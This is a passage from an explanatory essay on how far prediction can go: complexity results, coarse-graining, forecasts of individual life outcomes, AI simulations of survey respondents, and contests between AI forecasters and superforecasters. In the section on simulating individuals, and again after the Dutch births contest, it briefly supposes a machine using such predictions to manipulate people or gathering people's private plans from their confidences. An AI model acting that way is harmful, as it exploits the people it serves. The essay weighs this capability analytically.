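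The exponent now grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. With logarithms in base 2, the factor $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is still about 0.66 when $n$ is $2^{100}$, before counting the constant hidden in the $O$. The constants are enormous. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any problem with fewer than $2^{131,071}$ variables and clauses (the individual conditions). Majdoddin (2026) estimates in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* that an improved version of Anthropic's method would start to beat the best older methods at about $2^{8.6 \text{ billion}}$ variables. For comparison, the observable universe contains about $2^{266}$ atoms.

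Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new method will never beat the solvers engineers already use. The method also gives no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Many of the theoretical barriers remain in a slightly weaker form. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that is consistent with the new algorithms. This conjecture still rules out running times such as $2^{n^{0.99}}$ for 3-SAT, and the paper shows that many results based on ETH need only a small change in the exponent.

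The refutation is a good reason to distrust claims that a superintelligence could never do something because a widely believed conjecture implies it is impossible. People believe such conjectures partly because many have tried and failed to disprove them. Bill Gasarch, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), calls failures of this kind worth noting but "not mathematical evidence". However, refuting this famous conjecture did not bring a sudden jump in practical power.

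The other result concerns multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers, or matrices, which simulations and neural networks do a great deal. The school method takes about $n^3$ steps, and decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October. In November OpenAI released a proof that the exponent can go no lower, and formalised that result in the proof checker Lean. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an independent proof that 9/4 is achievable.

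Doubling the size of very large matrices therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the school method and 4 if the exponent had been 2, as many researchers expected. Unlike ETH, which was only a conjecture, this limit is proved, so no intelligence can get past it. But it covers only exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices, so a forecaster can still save work if most entries are zero or if an approximate answer will do. Maier adds that the result doesn't change practical computing.

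Nobody knows whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, a question called P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every possible one.

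Fortnow believes that P differs from NP and doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime. A reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months. Recent events support the reader's view, since Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding new proofs within five years. But whether P equals NP may matter less for forecasting than it seems. Fortnow explains that if they are equal, the algorithm could still be too slow to use, and if they differ, existing programs could still work well on the problems people care about.

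### Leaving out the details

Most useful predictions avoid exact simulation by coarse-graining, or replacing a detailed description with a few summary quantities. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about $10^{27}$ air molecules. Nobody can track them all, but the pressure depends almost entirely on the temperature and the number of molecules per cubic metre. Averages over many molecules are far more predictable than the motion of any one molecule because individual deviations largely cancel out. If $N$ molecules move independently, the share in the left half of the room typically varies by about one part in $\sqrt{N}$, which here is one part in 35 trillion.

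A coarse description is useful for forecasting if its present state is enough to predict its future state. Let $F$ be the detailed rule for one time step, $C$ the operation that summarises the details, and $G$ a rule that uses only the summary. Coarse-graining works exactly if

$$C\left(F^{k}(x)\right) = G\left(C(x)\right)$$

for every starting state $x$. Running $k$ detailed steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and taking one coarse step.

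In 2004, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld took the 256 simplest rules of the kind Wolfram studies, grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, and looked for a simpler rule that the blocks obeyed. They found one for 240 of the rules, including rule 110, which can simulate any computer, so some questions about its details are undecidable. They found none for the other 16, which include rule 30. A system can therefore be easy to predict in outline even when no shortcut can predict its details, although the outline can't answer every question.

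Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that AI has progressed less through brute-force search than through better rules of thumb and simplified models that greatly reduce the number of possibilities to consider. A superintelligence might find useful summary quantities that people have missed, and this would probably improve its predictions more than raw computing speed would.

A summary of a system is enough to predict an outcome only if the outcome doesn't depend on the details the summary leaves out. The ocean contains about $5 \times 10^{46}$ water molecules, but the US tide service predicts the tides at a port years ahead by adding 37 regular cycles, whose sizes and timings come from past measurements there. Storms can raise the water by several metres more, but nobody can include this in next year's tide table because it depends on the weather.

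## How predictable individual people and social outcomes are

People have routines, and a forecaster who knows them can often predict where someone will be next Tuesday morning. Predicting how a person's life will turn out is much harder, even with thousands of facts about them.

### Predicting teenagers' lives from 12,942 variables

The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It drew on a study that has followed children born in large American cities around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected from interviews, home visits and tests between the child's birth and age nine. They also released six outcomes at age 15 for half the families and asked for predictions of the same outcomes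 for the rest. 160 teams submitted valid entries.

The organisers scored the entries by

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the predictions}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average}}.$$

Perfect predictions have an $R^2$ of 1, and predicting the average for everybody gives an $R^2$ of 0. For yes-or-no outcomes, $R^2$ is the proportion by which the predictions' Brier score is lower than that of a forecaster who knows only how common the outcome is.

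The best $R^2$ was 0.23 for material hardship, such as trouble paying for food or bills, and 0.19 for the child's school grades. It was between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes, which were the child's perseverance, whether the family was evicted, and whether the child's main carer lost a job or took part in job training. The 0.19 for grades means that the typical error was only about 10 percent smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child, because the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

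A simple model with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winning models. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth (race, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to each other than the best predictions were to the actual outcomes. They also tended to be wrong about the same families. This suggests that the errors came mainly from the data rather than from any team's choice of method.

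Nine years later, predictions are hardly better. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median $R^2$ was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

A few outcomes were much more predictable. The $R^2$ was 0.62 for the teenager's height and 0.53 for household income. But a model with a single variable also scored 0.53 on income, and a model using only the child's sex and height at nine matched the best model of height. High scores like these mostly reflect that some things change slowly or in regular ways. *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a 2025 review, describes as "illusory predictability" the apparent accuracy of forecasts of the h-index, a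 measure of how many well-cited papers a scientist has written. These forecasts look accurate largely because the h-index accumulates.

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine-learning methods, so their results don't rule out that a large language model would do better on the same data.

### Why the best model missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or below the winning model's predictions.

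They divide the error into two parts, much like the Brier score formula earlier. Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes within a group of people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction for that group and the group's true average. The interviews suggested several reasons why children who looked identical in the data ended up with different grades.

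- Something happened after age nine. A girl called Bella had a stable childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 and got 1.75. In the term that counted, he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games.
- Nobody had asked about something important. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning and her grandparents took her in.
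- The survey recorded something too crudely. Hennessey said at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the lowest option available. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

These explanations are plausible, but people can find a plausible explanation for almost any surprising outcome after it happens. Many children lose a parent and keep up their grades, so knowing about Bella's father might have improved the prediction for her and worsened it for someone else. Lundberg and colleagues themselves did not find a short list of missing questions that they think would have greatly improved the predictions.

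They also explain that "more data" can mean two different things. Adding families reduces learning error but not irreducible error. Adding facts about each family reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because every new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible kinds of family. With 12,942 such facts there would be $2^{12,942}$ kinds, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Any model therefore has to assume that most combinations don't matter, and it may be wrong about which ones do.

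### Where people are and when they die

In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues published a much more impressive number in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. They had three months of phone records for 50,000 people, showing the nearest mast each time someone used their phone. From the order in which each person visited places, they estimated how uncertain the person's location in the next hour would be to someone who knew all the earlier locations. The typical uncertainty was 0.8 bits, equivalent to choosing between $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, equally likely places.

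They then turned this uncertainty, $S$, into a prediction ceiling $\Pi$, the largest share of hours that any method could get right:

$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1).$$

$N$ is the number of places the person visits. $H(\Pi)$ is the uncertainty about whether a guess is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about where the person is if the guess is wrong. For $S = 0.8$ and 64 places, $\Pi$ is about 0.93.

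The 93 percent figure is a calculated upper limit on accuracy, not the measured accuracy of a working predictor. Guessing that a person was at their usual place for that hour was right about 70 percent of the time. The limit is high partly because people tend to stay where they are from one hour to the next. In 2017 Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard used location data from 604 people to study a harder problem, predicting which different place a person would go to next. The upper limit for that was about 71 percent.

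*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) introduced another well-known success, life2vec. The model treats a life like a text in which each event, such as a heart attack, a pay rise or a house move, is a word. After training on the national records of six million Danes, it predicted whether people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It was right about 79 percent of the time in a test where half of the people had died.

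In the general population, far fewer than half of people in that age range die within four years. Suppose 3 percent do, and the model is right about 79 percent of those who die and 79 percent of those who survive. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 24 of the 30 who die but also flag 204 of the 970 who survive, so only about one in ten flagged people would die within the four years. An insurer could make good use of these predictions, but they are far from precise enough to show when a particular person will die.

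The scores so far measure different things:

| What is predicted | Score | What the score measures | Score of a very simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material hardship, six years ahead | 0.23 | Share of squared error removed | 0, from predicting the average |
| Household income, six years ahead | 0.53 | Share of squared error removed | 0.53, from one earlier variable |
| Location in the next hour | 93% | Calculated ceiling on correct guesses | 70%, from the usual place at that hour |
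| Death within four years | 79% | Correct guesses when half of the people died | 50%, from tossing a coin |

The results in the second column are not directly comparable because they use different measures. If 6 percent of families face eviction, a forecaster who says that none of them will is right 94 percent of the time, but has an $R^2$ slightly below zero. The time horizons also differ, from an hour to six years. Hofman, Sharma and Watts argued in 2017 that researchers needed to standardise how they evaluate predictions about society, partly because results are hard to compare without a common measure.

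Newer models can work with less data. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on records of about 65,000 people beat traditional methods across 18 tasks. But in a recent Dutch contest to predict births, described below, an adapted version of life2vec did slightly worse than a conventional method.

### AI that answers as a particular person

To manipulate someone, a machine might find it more useful to predict how they would respond to a question or an offer than to predict their grades or income in six years. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested such predictions in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they have since revised with current models.

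An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their life stories and their views on society, for about two hours each. The participants then answered survey questions, played games for real money and took part in five experiments, and they repeated these tasks two weeks later. The researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each person would. They gave it different amounts of information about the person, but withheld their answers to the questions being tested.

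| Method | Answers right on the General Social Survey |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer for everybody | 59.3% |
| Claude, given age, sex, race and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Claude, given the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model, also trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The participants' own earlier answers | 79.5% |

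Given only basic facts about a person, one of the strongest models available did hardly better than predicting the most common answer for everybody. More information about the individual improved the predictions. A much simpler method based on decision trees scored 72.6 percent from basic facts and other survey answers, although it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the same questions. These methods are very different but reached almost the same score, which suggests there may not be much more to extract from this kind of data.

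An earlier version of the work became known for a figure of 85 percent. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this was the simulations' accuracy divided by how often people repeated their own answers two weeks later, not the share of answers that were right. The adjustment is reasonable, but it raises every method's score. Giving everybody the most common answer would score 75 percent by the same calculation. It is more informative to measure improvement over that baseline. The interview and survey together closed about two thirds of the gap between the baseline and people's own consistency.

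In principle, a machine could predict some people's answers better than their own previous answers do. Suppose somebody gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time. Two of their answers will match only 82 percent of the time, but a predictor that always names the usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time.

The simulations did much worse when money was at stake. In five economic games, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger, none of them predicted an individual's choices better than the average of all participants did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for simulations given all the information, 0.28 for predicting the mean, and 0.21 for using people's own earlier choices. The simulated people were too rational and tended to choose whatever earned them the most. I think this matters more than the survey results for claims about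 manipulation, because a manipulator needs to know what people do, and a two-hour conversation did little to help the model predict that.

In *Centaur* (2024, published in Nature in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues made a more general attempt to predict behaviour. They built the Centaur model by further training an existing language model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. For participants whose choices were not in the training data, Centaur typically gave the choice they made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for specialised psychological models. That is an improvement across a very wide range of tasks, but a lot of uncertainty remains about each choice.

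Critics doubt that Centaur models the mind at all. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. That alone doesn't weaken Centaur as a forecaster, since a predictor can be useful without working like a mind. But Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. This suggests that its predictions could fail badly in situations unlike those in its training data, which a machine would often face when trying something new on people.

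### Averages are easier than individuals

If each of 10,000 families has a 6 percent chance of eviction, about 600 will be evicted, and the total will typically be within about 24 of 600 if the evictions are independent. A forecaster can know this without knowing which families will be evicted. Many goals need only this kind of forecast. For example, a political party wants to know how many votes a policy will gain, and it doesn't matter much whose votes they are.

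AI systems now predict fairly well how groups of people answer surveys. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports on a model small enough to run on a laptop. On survey questions it was not trained on, about 4.5 percent of a group's predicted answers would have to change, on average, to match the real distribution. But using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6 percent, so most of this accuracy comes from groups being alike. On opinion surveys, the model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a statistical model based on demographics.

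Language models can also forecast the average results of experiments. In 2024 Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4, by now an old model, to predict the effects in 70 survey experiments on Americans. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was no lower for studies that had not been published when the model was trained, so memorization alone can't explain it.

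Park and colleagues found something similar with their simulated participants. Across their five experiments, the simulated effects had a correlation of 0.92 with the real ones, though five is very few. But the simulations exaggerated the effects, typically by a factor of 4.9 even with the interview and survey data, so they were much better at ranking effects than at estimating their size. Ranking is often enough to choose between messages, but a planner who trusted the estimated sizes would expect far too much from each message.

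### Hits and viral posts

Errors in predicting individuals cancel out in a group's total only if people act more or less independently. When people copy each other, a small early difference can grow, and the total becomes hard to predict too.

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts showed this in 2006 with the Music Lab experiment. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers put some visitors in a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. They divided the others at random among eight separate "worlds", where visitors could also see how often people in the same world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads.

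The songs' popularity differed a lot between worlds. "Lockdown" ranked 26th in the group that couldn't see other people's choices, but it ranked first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. When the researchers made the download counts more prominent by listing songs in order of popularity, the songs' success became more unequal and less predictable.

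Nobody could have predicted these results from the songs and the audience's tastes, because both were essentially the same in every world. The results differed because of who happened to arrive first and what they chose. Laplace's demon would have known this in advance too. A realistic forecaster could wait for the first few hundred downloads, which would make the forecast more accurate but mean predicting less far ahead.

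In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and Watts (2016) tried to predict how far posts would spread on Twitter, using a huge amount of data about users, content and past success. Their best models explained less than half of the variance ($R^2 < 0.5$).

To find out whether better data would help, the researchers simulated posts spreading from person to person through a network similar to Twitter. In the simulation, they knew how good each post was and could rerun it many times to see how much its reach varied by luck. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* reports that accurate predictions were possible in theory, but only if the posts were nearly alike and the forecaster knew their quality perfectly. Even slight uncertainty about quality made the best possible predictions much less accurate. The researchers concluded that the realistic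 limit on accuracy was probably not far above what they had already achieved.

That conclusion depends on how well the simulation represents Twitter. Models in 2016 were also poor at interpreting what a post said, so current AI could probably estimate quality better. But the simulations suggest that moderately better estimates of quality would improve predictions only moderately, and Music Lab shows that a song's success would still depend heavily on luck even if we knew its average appeal perfectly.

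### How much of the error better data could remove

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), a reply to Lundberg and colleagues, objects to calling any of these errors irreducible without saying what the forecaster knows. It correctly notes that an outcome that is hard to predict from one set of data may be easy to predict from another. It also suggests that life trajectories might become trivial to predict, but this is a guess, and a recent study gives some reason to doubt it.

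*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. One part used official records on the work, income, housing and family ties of about 6 million people. The other used a detailed survey, with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the share of predicted births that happened with the share of actual births that the model predicted. A perfect model scores 1.

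The best model scored 0.59 with the official records and 0.76 with the survey. Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get, but the survey model also had smaller errors when the researchers tested both on the same people. The official records were less useful because they did not include people's plans. A model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64. Training on the official records of more people would hardly have helped, because the gains became marginal after about 100,000 people.

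Sivak and colleagues then estimated the best possible F1 score for the survey by simulating a population in which everyone's plans are known and never change. Only biology is left to chance: how long a couple takes to conceive, whether the pregnancy lasts, and whether contraception fails. The estimate ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. Biological chance would then explain between a quarter and just over half of the gap between the best model's score and a perfect score. The rest comes from imperfect data and methods, or from other kinds of chance that the simulation left out, such as couples separating.

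Someone who could measure enough inside the body might predict some of the biological chance, but they would need data on individual cells and the details of each menstrual cycle. The contest was in 2024, so its language models were much weaker than today's. Better models might predict more from the same records, although very different methods all performed about equally well.

The contest suggests that an AI system would learn more about people's futures by talking to them than by collecting more official records. A system that millions of people confide in would learn of plans that no government database contains, and it could keep its information up to date. The researchers predicting Bella's grades had data only up to age nine, six years before the outcome. A system still in contact with her family would have learned of her father's death soon after it happened and could have revised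 its forecast, even though it could not have predicted the death.

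## How well AI forecasts world events

The Dutch contest to predict births compared computer models with each other. For elections, wars and interest rates, researchers can also compare AI with the best human forecasters, because both can answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made a clear prediction about how that comparison would turn out.

### The argument that people are near the ceiling

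In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks. They attribute machines' large advantage in chess to speed, since chess rewards fast calculation and people calculate slowly. They argue that most real tasks don't need that speed. When a task does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automated tool for the fast part and people keep control of the rest.

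In many other areas they think there is a high irreducible error, which they describe as "unavoidable error due to the inherent stochasticity of the phenomenon", and that "human performance is essentially near that limit". They name two such areas. One is persuading people to act against their own interests, which a later section covers. The other is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. "We predict that AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans", they write, and they have in mind particularly teams of people with simple automated tools. They admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.)

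In terms of the Brier score formula from the first section, they claim that trained people have already reduced $(p-q)^2$ almost to zero, so nearly all of the remaining error is $q(1-q)$. They measure neither term. Their claim also doesn't rule out raising the ceiling on accuracy with more information. A machine that read every local newspaper in every language would know more than any team of people.

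### Contests between AI and top forecasters

The paper *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark made up entirely of questions about the future, so no model can have read the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, sets 500 new questions every two weeks, in two halves that count equally. One half consists of "dataset" questions, which a program writes from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half consists of "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives examples from 2025, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September, and whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

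The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people whose past forecasts of world events were among the most accurate. In 2024, this median was clearly more accurate than the best model's forecasts (p < 0.001, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand).

By July 2026 that gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41. Cassi's system was in first place and was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events. On an early leaderboard that covers only dataset questions,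 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate contest in which a team of ten professional forecasters, called Pros, competes against the ten best AI bots. The organisers hide the Pros' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them, and combine each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median. According to Metaculus's report on spring 2026, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual outcome to the probability the Pros gave it. The bots would score −20, for example, if they gave the actual outcome a 50 percent chance and the Pros gave it 61 percent.

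| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6, judging from the p-value |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December, reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points in summer (p = 0.935). That lead is no evidence that they were better, but it doesn't prove equality either, because the true gap could be several points in either direction. Four of the ten Pros still beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

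Bots can also forecast more questions than people can. In spring the Pros answered 99 questions, while the bots answered up to 297. A system as accurate as a professional can forecast thousands of questions at once and update every forecast hourly, which no team of people could manage.

Open tournaments show the same trend. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he retracts that claim and reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August, including first. He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the claim, but anyone can check the ranking on the public leaderboard.

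### Objections to the parity results

The best-known critic of the ForecastBench result is Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024. The organisers adjust statistically for differences between the old and new questions, and they admit that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers as news arrives.

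Metaculus's contest addresses the first complaint, because its Pros forecast the same questions as the bots in the same season. It only partly addresses the second, because taking the median of ten forecasts isn't the same as having the forecasters discuss the questions. In the tournaments that first identified superforecasters, teams had Brier scores about 0.01 to 0.05 lower than individuals with similar training. Some of that gain probably comes from pooling opinions, which a median also does, but the rest could still be larger than the difference between Cassi and the superforecasters on market questions, which is about 0.005. Nobody has yet tested the best AI systems against the kind of team that Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind.

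The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result seems to have come out by early December.

Good Judgment also objects that dataset questions reward looking up a lot of figures, which machines do well, and that some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The Forecasting Research Institute agrees about the dataset questions, which is why it emphasized Cassi's lead on the others. The spring results of the Metaculus contest also fit the objection. The bots were 3.5 points ahead on numerical questions and 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions, though these groups were too small for firm conclusions.

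The third and, I think, most serious objection is that ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, so an entrant can score well by submitting that price. Good Judgment points out that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, used 423,396 forecasts to check whether any entry had done better than the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the few that would look good by luck.

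ForecastBench also runs simple baseline models with and without the price. On the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50, they typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by copying the price.

This result is bad for most of the entries, but less so for the best ones. The test compares forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, but entrants were shown a price that was ten days older and slightly less accurate. Two entries beat even the newer price. Cassi's Brier score was 0.022 lower than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower. Each result looks significant on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), but neither is significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Dominus argues that readers can rely on the uncorrected p-values, because other people had singled out these two entries before the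 analysis. Either way, the same conclusion applies to the best people and the best machine. The superforecasters saw the price too, and some mentioned it in their reasoning.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from June, estimates that leading models add almost no information to a market price and that two years of larger models hadn't changed this, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. But it used only one round of human forecasts, and it appeared about two weeks before Cassi overtook the superforecasters on market questions.

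The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices. Before a rate cut in September 2025, the superforecasters held their forecast of a cut at 100 percent, while the market's was in the low 90s. The higher forecast gained them little, because moving from 92 percent to 100 on an event that happens improves the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064. A forecaster who says 100 percent and is wrong gets the worst possible score.

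Some evidence suggests that AI forecasts contain information that prediction market prices lack. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report from Bridgewater's AIA Labs, describes a system that did worse than the market consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus gave better results than the consensus alone. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a founder says that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Trading profits would be strong evidence, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about their results.

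### A shared ceiling or a crossing point

A tie between people and AI in forecasting doesn't show how much either could improve. Suppose both have an average Brier score of 0.10 on some set of questions. If the irreducible error is 0.095, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither can improve much. If it is 0.05, half of the error comes from mistakes that a better forecaster wouldn't make, and AI has caught up with people on its way to surpassing them.

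Daniel Reeves thinks forecasters are already near the limit. In a 2010 study of American football and box-office revenue, he and his colleagues found that the errors of prediction markets were only 3 to 6 percent smaller than those of simple statistical models. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a response to Reeves, gives about a 70 percent chance that AI will pull far ahead and predicts that the question will be settled within a year or two.

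The reply is that a small percentage improvement can be a large advance. In the football data, knowing how good the two teams were improved the forecasts only about twice as much as switching from the statistical model to the market did. Sports leagues also try to keep results uncertain, for example by capping what teams can spend on players. World events seem to leave more room to improve on simple guessing. Prediction markets beat simple guessing on football by about 0.04 Brier points, while the Metaculus Pros beat it by about 0.13 on their questions.

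The same post makes three rough guesses about how good AI forecasting could get, based on past advances in forecasting and chess. If a market gives a 50 percent chance to something that will in fact happen, the best possible AI would on average give it 54, 56 or 62 percent, depending on the guess. The arithmetic is very loose, but even the highest figure is far from omniscience. An advantage of that size would still be worth a lot to a trader or a government.

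The Bridgewater result is weak evidence against a shared ceiling on forecasting accuracy. Adding an AI forecast improved the market consensus, which could only have happened by luck if the consensus had already made the best possible use of public information. The result suggests that forecasts can be more accurate than the market's, but not by how much.

In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI will soon start improving itself, and that the resulting models will overturn calculations about what AI can't do. This answers arguments based on the weaknesses of present systems, but not arguments based on irreducible error, which a cleverer forecaster can't reduce without finding new information. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* argues that the same present could lead to several different futures. That is a reason to doubt that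 perfect prediction is possible, but it doesn't show how close people are to the best possible prediction.

Future scores could largely settle whether AI and human forecasters share a ceiling on accuracy or AI is overtaking people. If there is a shared ceiling, the bots' score in the Metaculus contest should stay close to zero even as the underlying models become much better at mathematics and programming. Different AI systems should also get similar scores, and combining them with people should help very little. If AI is overtaking people, the bots should go on to lead by 5 points, then 10.

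One season is too noisy to tell, because its margin of error is about 6 points. Metaculus now holds about three seasons a year, and pooling six would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points, or somewhat more because questions from the same season often depend on the same events. A steady lead of 5 points would therefore be detectable within two years. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is consistent with either possibility.

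Professionals will probably consult AI more and more, which would make human and AI forecasters harder to compare. Their scores would stay close even if AI did nearly all the forecasting. ForecastBench's markets have the same problem, since some of the traders are already bots. A fair comparison needs some human forecasters who agree to work without AI.

### Sotala's case that AI could do better than experts

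In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that this doesn't mean people are anywhere near them, and points to the large differences between human forecasters.

The evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run from 2011. After the first year, superforecasters had a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other participants. They were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. A newspaper reported that they did about 30 percent better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, though the agencies never confirmed this. If the report is right, the analysts' extra information made more accurate forecasts possible, but they fell further short of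 the best forecasts they could have made.

At least some of the superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on their forecasts, so they probably didn't consider far more factors than everyone else. Sotala infers that modest improvements in method can bring large gains in foresight.

He also describes how a machine might make such gains. One superforecaster, Bill Flack, had to estimate whether tests on Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. He broke this into smaller questions, asking whether polonium could survive in a body for several years, who could have put it there, and whether each suspect had access to it. A person has to work through such questions one at a time while keeping the whole problem in mind, and some research suggests that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes. An AI could investigate all the questions at once, combine the results in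 an explicit model with thousands of variables, and correct the model when a forecast failed.

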